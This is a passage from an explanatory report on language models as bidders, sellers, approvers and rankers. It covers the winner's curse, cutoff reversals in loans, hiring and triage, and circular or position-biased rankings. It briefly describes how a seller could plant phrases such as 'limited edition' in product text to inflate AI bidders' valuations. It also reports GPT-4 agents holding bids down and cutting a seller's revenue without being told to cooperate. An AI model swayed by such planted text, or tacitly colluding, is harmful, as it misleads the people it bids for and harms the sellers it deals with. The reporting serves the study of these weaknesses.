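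The shared part of the error has a standard deviation of about $87 and moves every bid in the same direction. When it raises the estimates by $87, the highest of five is about $145 too high on average. When it lowers them by $87, the highest is about $29 too low on average, and the seller loses instead of the winner. The winner loses less on average than with independent errors, but its results vary more between auctions, with a standard deviation of $93 instead of $67.

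When bidders make the same error, each may fail to notice it because rivals' similar bids seem to confirm its own estimate. The error may also repeat. A model that overvalues one pallet of phones will probably overvalue the next, so buying many pallets won't average out the loss.

Sellers have a reason to make bidding models overvalue their products. Sun and colleagues warn that someone could do this by planting phrases such as "limited edition" in a product description. If all the bidders use the same model, one phrase could raise every bid.

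### How well language models choose bids

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested the choice of a bid separately from the valuation of the item. In the private-value auctions, the prompt told each bidder exactly what the item was worth to it. The latest version, from September 2026, covers five models released in 2024 and 2025. Only one of them, GPT-5-mini, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

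Each auction in the main experiments had three bidders, all using the same model through separate calls. The prompt explained the rules and told them to maximise their expected profit. The researchers used seven formats:

- First-price and second-price auctions with independent private values between $0 and $49.
- A sealed second-price auction and two ascending clock auctions with affiliated values. Each value was the sum of a shared random amount and a personal one, so a bidder with a high value could expect its rivals to have high values too. In a clock auction, the price rises in steps and bidders decide at each step whether to stay in.
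- First-price and second-price auctions with a common value between $20 and $29. Each bidder saw only an estimate, which could be up to $20 too high or too low.

The table shows how far bids were, on average, from the theoretically correct bids in the five sealed-bid formats. The private-value figures are percentages of the average correct bid. The common-value figures use a different scale and can be compared only with each other. The results for people were reconstructed from published summaries of laboratory experiments.

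| Bidder | First-price, private | Second-price, private | Second-price, affiliated | First-price, common | Second-price, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% | 9.3% | 47.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 30.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% | 10.7% | 60.0% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% | 9.6% | 54.1% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 59.5% | 30.9% |
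| Llama 3 8B | 38.2% | 54.9% | 53.1% | 53.7% | 32.3% |

GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly when it was given its value for the item. In first-price auctions, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini bid too close to their values. Of their bids that missed the correct amount by more than 2%, between 86% and 98% were too high. Claude's bids averaged about 83% of its value instead of the correct 67%, which roughly halves the profit from a win.

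People usually bid too much in second-price auctions as well, but most of the models tended to bid too little. With independent values, 81% of GPT-4o's wrong bids and all of Gemini's were too low, while two-thirds of Claude's were too high. With affiliated values, all five models mostly bid too little. These mistakes reduce profit only slightly. If rivals bid their true values in the three-bidder auction, bidding 9% below one's own value lowers expected profit by about 2%.

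The clock auctions made bidding easier for GPT-4o, whose average error fell below 1%. GPT-5-mini stated the correct strategy but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so the researchers recorded no bids from it. A company using it in a live auction could have lost every item.

Describing the same auction differently also changed the bids. Shah and colleagues told models bidding in a sealed second-price auction to think of their bid as the price at which they would automatically leave an auction with rising prices. GPT-4o's average error fell from 11.8% to 6.2%, but Gemini's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. Over 15 rounds with feedback, GPT-4o's errors in first-price auctions were the same in the last five rounds as in the first five.

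GPT-4o responded to the closing rule in a simulated marketplace modelled on eBay. When the auction ended at a fixed time, the winner made its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. When late bids could extend the auction, this happened in 2 of 30. People bidding on eBay and early Amazon showed the same difference.

### Common values are harder

GPT-5-mini's skill did not carry over to common-value auctions, where it made large errors. All five models made larger errors under first-price rules than under second-price rules, as people do. Shah and colleagues interpret this difference as a stronger winner's curse in first-price auctions, but they report winners' actual profits only for GPT-4o.

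| Bidders | First-price: average profit | First-price: winners who profited | Second-price: average profit | Second-price: winners who profited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −$2.54 | 24% | $1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −$4.40 | 6% | $0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −$5.46 | 4% | −$2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −$5.55 | 0% | −$2.83 | 12% |

A loss of $5.55 is more than a fifth of the item's average value. GPT-4o corrected for part of the winner's curse. If the estimates were as noisy as in the main experiment, bidders that bid their estimates in a first-price auction would have lost $12 on average with four bidders and $15 with seven. But GPT-4o's correction was too small, and its losses grew as more bidders joined. People made the same mistake in a 1986 experiment by Kagel and Levin, in which winners lost about $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven.

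### One phrase in a bidding prompt

The prompt can change bids even when every bidder knows exactly what the item is worth. In March 2024, Fish and colleagues ran repeated first-price auctions between two GPT-4 agents that valued the item at the same amount, v. In theory, each should bid v and earn nothing, because the other could profitably outbid any lower offer. After each auction, an agent learned whether it had won and what the lowest winning bid would have been.

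The researchers used two prompts that differed in one phrase. One reminded the agents that lower bids lead to lower payments and higher profits when they win, and the other reminded them that higher bids are more likely to win. Both statements are true. The researchers tested each prompt in 12 runs of 300 auctions.

Agents earned an average of 0.115v each with the first prompt and 0.006v with the second. At these profits, the seller of an item worth $100 to both bidders would receive about $77 with the first prompt and $99 with the second. The valuations were identical, so the difference came entirely from how the agents bid. As in the pricing experiments, nobody told the agents to cooperate, but here their restraint reduced the seller's revenue instead of raising buyers' prices.

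### Sellers and reserve prices

A seller can protect itself with a reserve price, the lowest price it will accept. In a second-price auction, the reserve also raises the price if only one bid exceeds it. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had three models set reserves over 60 rounds, with one, four, seven or ten simulated bidders. The models and the human sellers they were compared with knew how the bidders' values were distributed between $0 and $100.

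| Seller | Average reserve | Standard deviation | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $27.31 | $23.25 | $32.83 |
| GPT-4o | $16.12 | $11.68 | $33.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $18.22 | $7.60 | $34.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $23.37 | $8.44 | $34.54 |

The models earned slightly more than people, but their reserves were too low on average. In one of the study's two distributions, low values were common, and the best reserve is about $42, the value of r that maximises r × (1 − (r/100)^(1/3)). In the other, high values were common, and the best reserve is about $63. The best reserve doesn't depend on the number of bidders, but people raised theirs to nearly $40 as the number grew to ten.

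The models' mistakes are hard to see in the average profits because competition sets most prices when there are many bidders. With a single bidder, the reserve is the price, and GPT-4o set it at about $2 on average in those rounds. A $2 reserve would earn at most $2, while the best reserve would earn about $11 or $47 on average, depending on the distribution. A company that tested a selling agent only in auctions with many bidders could easily miss that it sets reserves too low.

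### Does better bidding make up for a wrong valuation?

In a second-price auction with private values, a skilled bidder bids exactly its estimate, so any error in the estimate becomes an equal error in the bid. A less skilled bidder can do better if its bidding mistake happens to offset the error. For example, if a model values an item worth $60 at $70 and the bidder habitually bids 10% too little, it will bid $63. If rival bids are spread evenly from $0 to $100, this reduces the average loss from the error from $0.50 to less than $0.05. Replacing that bidder with one that bids as well as GPT-5-mini would increase the loss. When the estimate is too low, however, the habit of underbidding increases the loss.

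Sun and colleagues' main experiment provides some evidence of how much valuations matter, because every model's estimates went into the same bidding algorithm. With a budget of $100,000, profits on items that buyers wanted ranged from a $1,072 loss using Llama 3 8B's estimates to a $5,872 gain using the trained model's. However, average accuracy didn't reliably predict profit. GPT-4's valuations were closer to market prices than GPT-3.5's but led to less than half the profit.

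Bidding skill is more useful with common values, because a skilled bidder allows for errors in its own estimate, but it has to know how large those errors are. If the five phone buyers believe their errors have a standard deviation of $100, they might bid $116 below their estimates to break even. If the standard deviation is actually $200, the winner will still lose about $116 on average. Auction theory also can't show that a model overvalues every pallet by $80. To find that out, the company would have to compare past estimates with resale prices.

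### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, an American property website, lost money on this kind of error without using a language model. Its Zillow Offers programme bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. In November 2021, the company announced that it would close the programme. In its third-quarter results, it reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy.

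Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter, which puts the write-down at about $31,000 per home. The company planned to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). That is an average of $400,000, so the error was roughly 8% of a home's price.

Zillow made offers to owners instead of bidding in formal auctions, but a similar selection probably took place. Owners who could get more elsewhere had reason to refuse, so Zillow was more likely to buy the homes it had overvalued. The published figures don't show how much of the loss this caused. Home prices also change between purchase and resale, and a mistaken forecast for the whole market affects thousands of homes at once.

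Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, blamed the closure of its home-buying business on "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". The company also said that the programme needed too much capital to become consistently profitable, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. Zillow had stopped signing new contracts in October because of a backlog of renovations. It sold 3,032 homes in the third quarter, less than a third as many as it bought, so it had committed to thousands of purchases before it could check its valuations against resale prices.

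## Accept-or-reject decisions at a cutoff

A cutoff decision is a yes-or-no choice that depends on whether a score or valuation passes a fixed limit. A booking program buys a room if the traveller's valuation is far enough above the price. A shop approves a refund if a complaint scores at least 70 out of 100, a bank approves loans by the same kind of rule, and a hospital system raises an alert when a patient's urgency score exceeds a set level. A small error in the score or valuation usually leaves the decision unchanged, but it can reverse it near the limit.

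### How often two runs disagree

Let d be the distance between a case's average score and the cutoff, and σ the standard deviation of the sampling noise. If the noise is normally distributed, a case above the cutoff passes with probability p = Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two runs disagree if the first accepts and the second rejects, or the reverse. Each has probability p(1 − p), so the chance of disagreement is 2p(1 − p). *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for repeated decisions about job applicants, borrowers and patients.

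| Distance from the cutoff | Two runs disagree | Ten runs are not unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.8% |
| 0.5σ | 43% | 98% |
| 1σ | 27% | 82% |
| 2σ | 4% | 21% |
| 3σ | 0.3% | 1% |

In the invented hotel example, the model's average valuation of room Y is $5 short of the booking cutoff. If single valuations vary around that average with a standard deviation of $10, the system books the room in 31% of runs, and two runs produce different decisions 43% of the time.

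The last column shows why published figures are hard to compare. A study that runs every case ten times and counts the cases where the decision ever changes will report a much higher number than one that compares two runs of the same system.

The total number of cases that change depends on how many lie near the cutoff. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the average scores of a bank's loan applications have a standard deviation of 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.

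| Cutoff | Accepted in each run | Changed between two runs | Accepted cases that a second run would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the mean | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 10 points above | 17% | 8% | 24% |
| 20 points above | 3% | 2% | 37% |

A stricter cutoff has fewer cases near it, so fewer decisions change between runs, but the changes make up a larger share of the acceptances. If the last row described a hospital's alerts, two runs would agree on 98% of all decisions, but more than a third of the alerts from the first run would disappear in the second.

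A high correlation between runs can be misleading when decisions depend on a cutoff. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model rated people's experiences from their written comments. The correlation between runs was 0.992, yet 13% of the paired scores differed, nearly all by one point. One point is enough to reverse a decision about anyone whose score is right at the cutoff. Real applicants may also be more concentrated near the cutoff than a bell curve suggests. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) argues that when a firm screens hundreds of thousands of résumés for one job, many of them probably lie close to the decision boundary.

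### When the same cases change every time

Because of sampling noise, a rejected applicant may pass by reapplying. Someone whose average score is one standard deviation of the noise below the cutoff has a 16% chance of passing each time, and a 58% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The bank can reduce the noise from 3 points to 1 by averaging nine answers for every loan application, which lowers the share of decisions that change between runs from 13% to 4–5%.

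Averaging repeated scores of the same text doesn't reduce a persistent discrepancy. Suppose the model always gives the same score to the same text, but each way of writing an application moves its score by a fixed amount, and these amounts have a standard deviation of 3. Two versions of the applications would still lead to different decisions in 13% of cases. Running either version again would change no decisions, so an applicant who resubmitted a rejected letter unchanged would be rejected again.

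A new prompt can also shift every score in the same direction. If it lowered each score by 3 points, about 12% of all applicants would go from acceptance to rejection, and nobody would go from rejection to acceptance.

Repeating a question is a poor test of whether a model's decision depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. In an audit of small models on multiple-choice questions about social groups, *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) found that re-running the questions changed 0.52% of the answers, while swapping the order of the options changed 38% to 73% of the answers from the least stable models.

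Settings that make a model repeat its decisions hide its inconsistency but don't remove it. In *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026), models managed the debts of simulated borrowers. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the software's random draws, reproduced all 144 decisions in one experiment. In a larger experiment, independent repeats agreed on only 92% of decisions. A company that fixed the seed would see no disagreement, but the choice of seed would still decide some cases.

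### Yes-or-no valuations

Some systems prompt the model for a yes or no instead of a number. This hides the model's cutoff, but researchers can find it by repeating the question at different prices and looking for the price at which half the answers are yes.

In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) used a published survey about taxes that pay for cleaner water. Six models advised a family of four on whether to vote for a policy that would cost it between $20 and $3,000 a year for five years. The models could reason before answering, and each answered every question ten times.

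For a family with an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 draws of the first round, which covered six policies and ten tax levels. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time when the tax was $3,000. The newer models responded to the cost. Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes at $3,000, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o were in between. Their votes depended on the price when the policy was for a distant river basin, but hardly at all when it was for the family's own basin.

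Haiku's votes were perfectly repeatable, but they never depended on the price, so they contain no usable valuation. Haiku did give usable valuations when asked directly for the highest tax that a family with an income of $100,000 should accept. Its median answers were between $575 and $1,650 a year, depending on the policy. With a $3,000 tax, software that relied on those figures would reject every policy, while software that asked Haiku to vote would accept every one, even for a poorer family.

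The cause could be a tendency to answer yes. Alexander and Kling always listed "No" first and did not swap the options, so they can't rule out an effect of order or wording. The newer models respond to cost but are still inaccurate. At the same income, Sonnet 5's valuations were about four times those of the people in the original survey, and Terra's were about six times.

*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) varied the payment instead of the cost. It tested six models, all now old, as assistants that accept or refuse offers for a user, such as a refund for waiting longer for an appointment. The payments ranged from €0.10 to €1,000, and each model received each offer five times. The table shows the payment at which each model became more likely than not to accept an hour's wait.

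| Prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | €0.20 | €0.96 | €1.82 | €5.32 | €11.09 |
| User writes in the first person | €1.19 | €0.92 | €4.41 | €2.49 | €6.74 |
| Model reasons before answering | under €0.10 | €0.92 | €1.51 | €3.23 | €10.50 |
| In Dutch | €0.52 | €1.72 | €2.59 | €10.88 | €29.99 |
| In Chinese | €0.70 | over €1,000 | €4.26 | €4.76 | €5.94 |

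Most of the models switched from no to yes over a narrow range of payments, so sampling noise affected few offers. Changing the prompt's wording, however, moved the cutoff. At €3, DeepSeek would usually accept and GPT-4o would usually refuse under the original prompt, and the first-person prompt would usually reverse both decisions. Rewording the prompt in English barely changed Llama's decisions, so a company that tested only in English would have judged it the most stable model. In Chinese, it refused every payment up to €1,000.

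A single cutoff doesn't describe all the answers. Some models refused €1,000 for waiting zero minutes and, when asked why, often replied that such an offer was suspicious. DeepSeek tended to refuse round payments for waiting, such as €10 or €100, though its answers were abruptly different for nearby amounts. While debugging their code, Cedro and colleagues found an offer for which changing one blank space turned Gemini's acceptance into a refusal, even at temperature zero.

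These results favour asking the model for a score and letting software apply the cutoff. Unlike a yes-or-no answer, a score at least shows how close the decision was. In tests on 210 résumés, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found that numerical scores generally distinguished changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did.

### Refunds, loans, jobs and triage

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) has the most detailed count of reversals. Priest took 1,000 real complaints about banks and other financial firms and had two models rewrite each one in 36 styles, such as those of an older person with a college degree or a younger one with less education. The models were told to keep every fact. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and a third system, Jev, then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Jev returns a probability for each remedy, and Priest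 set a cutoff on the probability of money so that Jev chose money as often as each GPT model.

| System | Versions that received money | Two versions disagree | Complaints with any disagreement among 36 versions | Paid versions that another version would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% | 28% |
| Jev | 8.6% or 11.4% | 2.6% to 3.3% | 10.0% to 12.6% | 11% to 19% |

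The last column follows from the first two because in half of the disagreements, the first version gets money and the second doesn't. For GPT-4o-mini, a disagreement rate of only 3.8% means that a customer whose complaint earned money would have had about a one-in-five chance of getting none if the complaint had been written in a different style.

Much of the disagreement between versions looks persistent. When Priest averaged Jev's probabilities over all six orders of the options, it fell only from 3.3% to 3.2%. Rewriting sometimes changed a fact, which would justify a different decision. Two other models checked a sample and flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites. But removing the flagged versions reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate in that sample only from 5.0% to 4.7%. The facts still influenced the systems, which responded far more strongly to a documented bank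 error than to any style.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 12B's loan approval rate was 3.5 percentage points higher when applications were in flawless English than when they contained errors. The model's written reasons almost never mentioned the language. One of the paper's examples, from a separate comparison of formal and casual style, is less convincing because a human loan officer might also see a difference between the two requests. The rejected casual applicant wanted a loan to "have some great times" on vacation, while the formal applicant wanted to give the family a rest.

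Past decisions in the prompt can strongly affect whether a model approves an application. Some systems retrieve similar cases and show them to the model with the written policy. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), changing the recorded outcomes of three such cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 41 to 46 percentage points in one experiment with DeepSeek. Precedents can legitimately guide a model when the policy is unclear, but if one of the recorded outcomes was a mistake, the model may repeat it for every similar applicant.

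In hiring, changing the model can matter more than changing the applicant's demographic details. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models reached different final judgments on 39% of résumés. *HALF* (2025) found that changing only demographic cues reversed 9.1% of Claude 4's accept-or-reject decisions and 37% of a very small Llama model's.

Some of these reversals might have happened even if the researchers had sent the same résumé twice, so they are not necessarily discrimination. Morla and colleagues measured this variation by repeating identical requests about hiring, lending and triage. Changing the name on an application reversed up to 21% of the decisions in some comparisons, but the scores under six different names typically varied no more than scores from six identical requests would. In a few hiring tests, names had a consistent effect, but it was much smaller than the variation between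 identical requests.

The average effect of names also looks small in newer models. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found no reliable difference between racial groups in shortlisting, loan approval or medical escalation. But an average can hide many individual reversals, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In Priest's study, the groups' chances of receiving money differed by less than half a percentage point, far less than the disagreement between individual versions.

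The evidence on medical decisions is mixed. *ALLMTS* (2026) ran 50 triage scenarios ten times each. A model with web search changed its assessment of 13 of them, while a system built on clinical guidelines placed 47 in the correct urgency band every time. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), three leading models chose between two courses of action in clinical cases. Paraphrasing a case changed their choice less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the identical case was repeated, and the difference was not statistically significant. These results suggest that rewording doesn't always cause many reversals, but they don't rule out a modest effect.

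### Are they only close calls?

A company could reply that most of these reversals hardly matter. Any cutoff separates people who are almost the same, and a bank that accepts a score of 70 and rejects 69 does this even without a language model. It makes little difference to the bank which of two nearly equal applicants gets the loan.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of models that graded students' chemistry answers and other texts, reports that Jev changed its verdict between runs only when its average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. A reversal can also correct a wrong decision, as *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) points out.

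But the reply covers only the bank's loss. Suppose that in the invented loan example the score measures how much each loan is worth to the bank, with a loan at the cutoff worth nothing. With noise of 3 points, the bank still earns about 96% of what perfect decisions would earn, because its mistakes are mostly about loans that are worth little either way. Yet 9% of applicants get the wrong decision, and someone who needs a car to get to work loses just as much if rejected with a score of 69 as with a score of 40. The bank therefore has little financial reason to fix a problem that is serious for applicants.

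Reversals also occur when the decision isn't close. Haiku voted for a $3,000 tax that was far above its own stated maximum, and Ford and colleagues' audit found reversals in which the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.23 to 0.49 between how uncertain four models were about a moral dilemma and how easily a change in its presentation reversed their verdict. Many reversals therefore happened in cases where the model had seemed sure, and referring only close cases to a person would miss them.

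How close an application is to the cutoff depends on the model's score, which may be wrong. If the model deducts 8 points for clumsy English, a strong application can end up near the cutoff and look borderline.

The fairness objection is strongest when the discrepancy persists. Noise at the cutoff works like a lottery among similar applicants, and some people would consider a deliberate lottery fair. A persistent discrepancy causes the same people to be rejected each time for something irrelevant, such as how they write. Priest cites Creel and Hellman's argument that arbitrary decisions matter more morally when one system makes them on a large scale. If one loan officer treats an applicant arbitrarily, the applicant can go to another bank, but that helps much less if the other bank uses the same model with a similar prompt.

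## Rankings and shortlists

An item's place in a ranking depends on the other items rather than on a fixed threshold. An applicant with a score of 80 might make a shortlist of ten only if the other applicants are weak. The result also depends on how the software requests the ranking, because a language model can rank items in three ways that often produce different orders.

### Three ways to rank

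The software can ask the model to score each item separately, then sort the items by score. It can show the model two items at a time, ask which is better, and combine the answers. Or it can put the whole list in one prompt and ask for a ranking or just the best item.

Ranking 500 patients takes 500 calls if the model scores each one separately, 124,750 if it compares every pair, and one call with a very long prompt if it orders the whole list. When items are scored separately, the prompt doesn't include the alternatives, and many items end up with the same score. Pairwise comparisons separate similar items better, but the results may contradict each other. In a whole list, every item has a different position, so position can affect the ranking more.

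Two of these methods conflict in the invented hotel example, where room X ranked above room Y in the item queries but below it in the direct comparison.

### Higher scores and lost comparisons

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such conflicts occur when a language model grades answers written by other models. The answers came from 580 questions in two public test sets. Each grading model scored answers from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed.

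| Judge | Score and comparison conflict | Groups of four with a contradiction | Groups of five with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 32.4% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 7.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 11.7% | 24.3% |

These figures make the inconsistency look worse than it is. The first column counts outright reversals, but also pairs where the scores were equal but one answer won the comparison, and pairs where the scores differed but the comparison was a tie. The other columns count a group if any three of its answers contradict each other, and a group of five contains ten sets of three. For Llama 3.1 70B, the 7.2% rate for groups of four implies that between 1.8% and 7.2% of the sets of three were contradictory.

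Most of the contradictions also involved ties. A judge might call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. This is reasonable if the two small differences become noticeable only when they add up.

Rounding causes part of the conflict between scores and comparisons, because two answers can both get a 4 even though the model picks one when it compares them. Wang, Song and colleagues used a 100-point scale instead and averaged all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. On the original scale, an answer with a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 would get 4.4. The new scores reduced Llama 3.1 70B's conflicts from 23.3% to 14.9%. Comparing each pair of answers in both orders and adding up the probabilities reduced the model's contradictions in groups of five answers from 15.2% to 4.4%.

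The judges in the table are all old models. A reasoning model that DeepSeek built from a small Llama did much worse than the ordinary version, giving conflicting judgments on 58.8% of pairs. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't necessarily make it a more consistent judge.

### Circles and knockouts

Comparisons can also form a cycle, like the preferences in a money pump, even when they follow a sensible-looking rule. For example, a hypothetical model might pick the higher-rated of two hotel rooms unless it costs over $10 more, in which case it picks the cheaper one.

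| Room | Price | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $116 | 4.0 |
| B | $108 | 3.5 |
| C | $100 | 3.0 |

Room A beats room B because it has a better rating and costs only $8 more, and room B beats room C for the same reason. But room C beats room A because it is $16 cheaper. Each comparison is easy to defend on its own.

Now suppose the software looks for the best room with a knockout, in which two rooms meet and the winner meets the third.

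| Room held back | First comparison | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C | A beats B | A |
| B | C beats A | B beats C | B |
| C | A beats B | C beats A | C |

A language model that compares three rooms in pairs may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the software compares two of the rooms and then compares the winner with the third, the third room always wins, because the only room that could beat it has already lost. The order of comparisons therefore decides which room the traveller gets, and a programmer may have set that order without much thought, for example alphabetically. The software makes only two of the three possible comparisons, so its records don't show that the preferences were circular.

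The same thing can happen in longer knockouts. Suppose each of ten rooms beats the next one on a list, and the tenth beats the first. Whoever sets the schedule can make any room win. Room 4 wins if the knockout starts with rooms 3 and 2, then brings in 1, 10, 9 and so on down to 4, because each newcomer beats the current winner. Jovine and colleagues' selection program, which picks a winner from each random batch and then holds a final, could have the same problem.

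### Combining comparisons into one order

Software can avoid the knockout by comparing every pair, or a large sample of pairs, and fitting one order to all the results. A standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a strength θ and assumes that the model prefers item i to item j with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The software finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

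The Bradley–Terry method can't distinguish a circular preference from no preference. Suppose the software compares each pair of three rooms, A, B and C, ten times. If the model has no preference, each room might win five times in each pairing. If the model has a firm circular preference, A beats B ten times, B beats C ten times, and C beats A ten times. In both cases, every room wins 10 of its 20 comparisons, so Bradley–Terry gives all three the same strength.

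HodgeRank, a least-squares method from 2011, ranks items using the size of each preference as well as its direction. If y is the amount by which the model's comparison puts item i above item j, the method chooses scores s that minimise the sum of (sᵢ − sⱼ − y)² over all the comparisons. Suppose the model's comparisons put A $10 above B, B $10 above C, and C $4 above A. The best-fitting scores put A $2 above B and B $2 above C. The final order is therefore A, B, C, although the direct comparison put C above A.

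The fitted scores differ from every answer in this example by $8, four times the gap between neighbouring rooms. HodgeRank keeps these differences and divides them into circles of three and longer loops. Users can find the circle by looking at the differences, but the final order alone doesn't show it.

### Households and emergency patients

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, looked for circular decisions about people, such as ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. They used housing assessments of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people in St. Louis, and records of 500 emergency patients. Three small models, all now old, decided which of two households was more vulnerable, or which of two patients needed to be seen first. The researchers sampled 40% of the possible pairs, combined the answers into a ranking, and repeated this with a new sample.

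If a model has compared every pair of items, the number of wins for each item is enough to count the circles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). In any set of three without a circle, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 sets, so the number of circles is the total number of sets of three minus the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all items. In a long list, at most about a quarter of the sets can be circular, which is also the share expected if coin flips decided every comparison.

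The table gives results for families and patients, calculated from the paper's published coefficients. "Reversed" is the share of pairs whose order differed between the two final rankings.

| Judge | Families: circles | Families: reversed | Patients: circles | Patients: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.4% | 6.0% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | 4.6% | 5.8% | 4.0% | 5.2% |
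| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.2% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

Even the lowest rate means more than half a million circles among the 500 patients. For families, Qwen had the most circles but also the most repeatable ranking, so someone who only compared two runs would have considered Qwen the most reliable. For patients, the differences in repeatability are too small to matter. Some reversals in both groups occurred because the two runs compared different pairs.

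The share of circles stayed about the same as the number of people grew. Pokharel and colleagues contrast this with a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced strengths, where the share falls quickly because most people in a long list are far apart in strength. But they varied the number of people by drawing random subsets from one set of comparisons. A random subset has the same expected share of circles as the full set, whatever caused the circles. This result therefore can't show that the models contradict themselves about clearly different cases.

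### Position in a list

When a model chooses from a whole list, an item's position can affect the choice as much as its price. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop in which a model saw eight products in two rows of four and bought one. The customer had no special requirements. They ran 500 trials for each of eight kinds of product, shuffling the positions and randomly changing prices, ratings, review counts and badges each time. This let them separate the effect of position from the product's appeal.

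The table applies their estimates to eight identical products. Without a position effect, each product would get 12.5% of the purchases.

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first column | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second column | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third column | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, fourth column | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Whole bottom row | 23% | 26% | 41% |

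All three models favoured the top row, but they differed in which columns they favoured. With Claude and GPT-4.1, a seller that moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales. With Gemini, the seller could raise its price by only 17%.

The effect persisted when the models received the products as a plain text list instead of a page layout, and telling them to ignore position made little difference. A shop also can't rely on a one-time correction. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top.

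The order in which candidates are listed still affects how newer models rank them. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026), DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude models ranked candidate products for a set of brands. When the researchers reversed the order, the models chose the same top product for only 43.6% to 72.5% of the brands. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing web pages and product listings so that AI systems rank or recommend them more highly.

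Longer lists may make the problem worse. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that, like Jev, return a probability for each option. They divided the share of questions a model answered correctly in every order they tried by its average accuracy. For OpenAI's Decisions API, this ratio fell from 97.8% with four options to 44.2% with 151. But the researchers tried as many orders as there were options, so each question with 151 options had 151 chances to fail instead of four. Part of the fall would occur even if the model were no more sensitive to order.

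Averaging a model's choices between two products over both orders of presentation can also hide a position effect completely. A model that always picks the first product then appears indifferent, as Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo warn in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shoppers.

### Why near-ties may not matter

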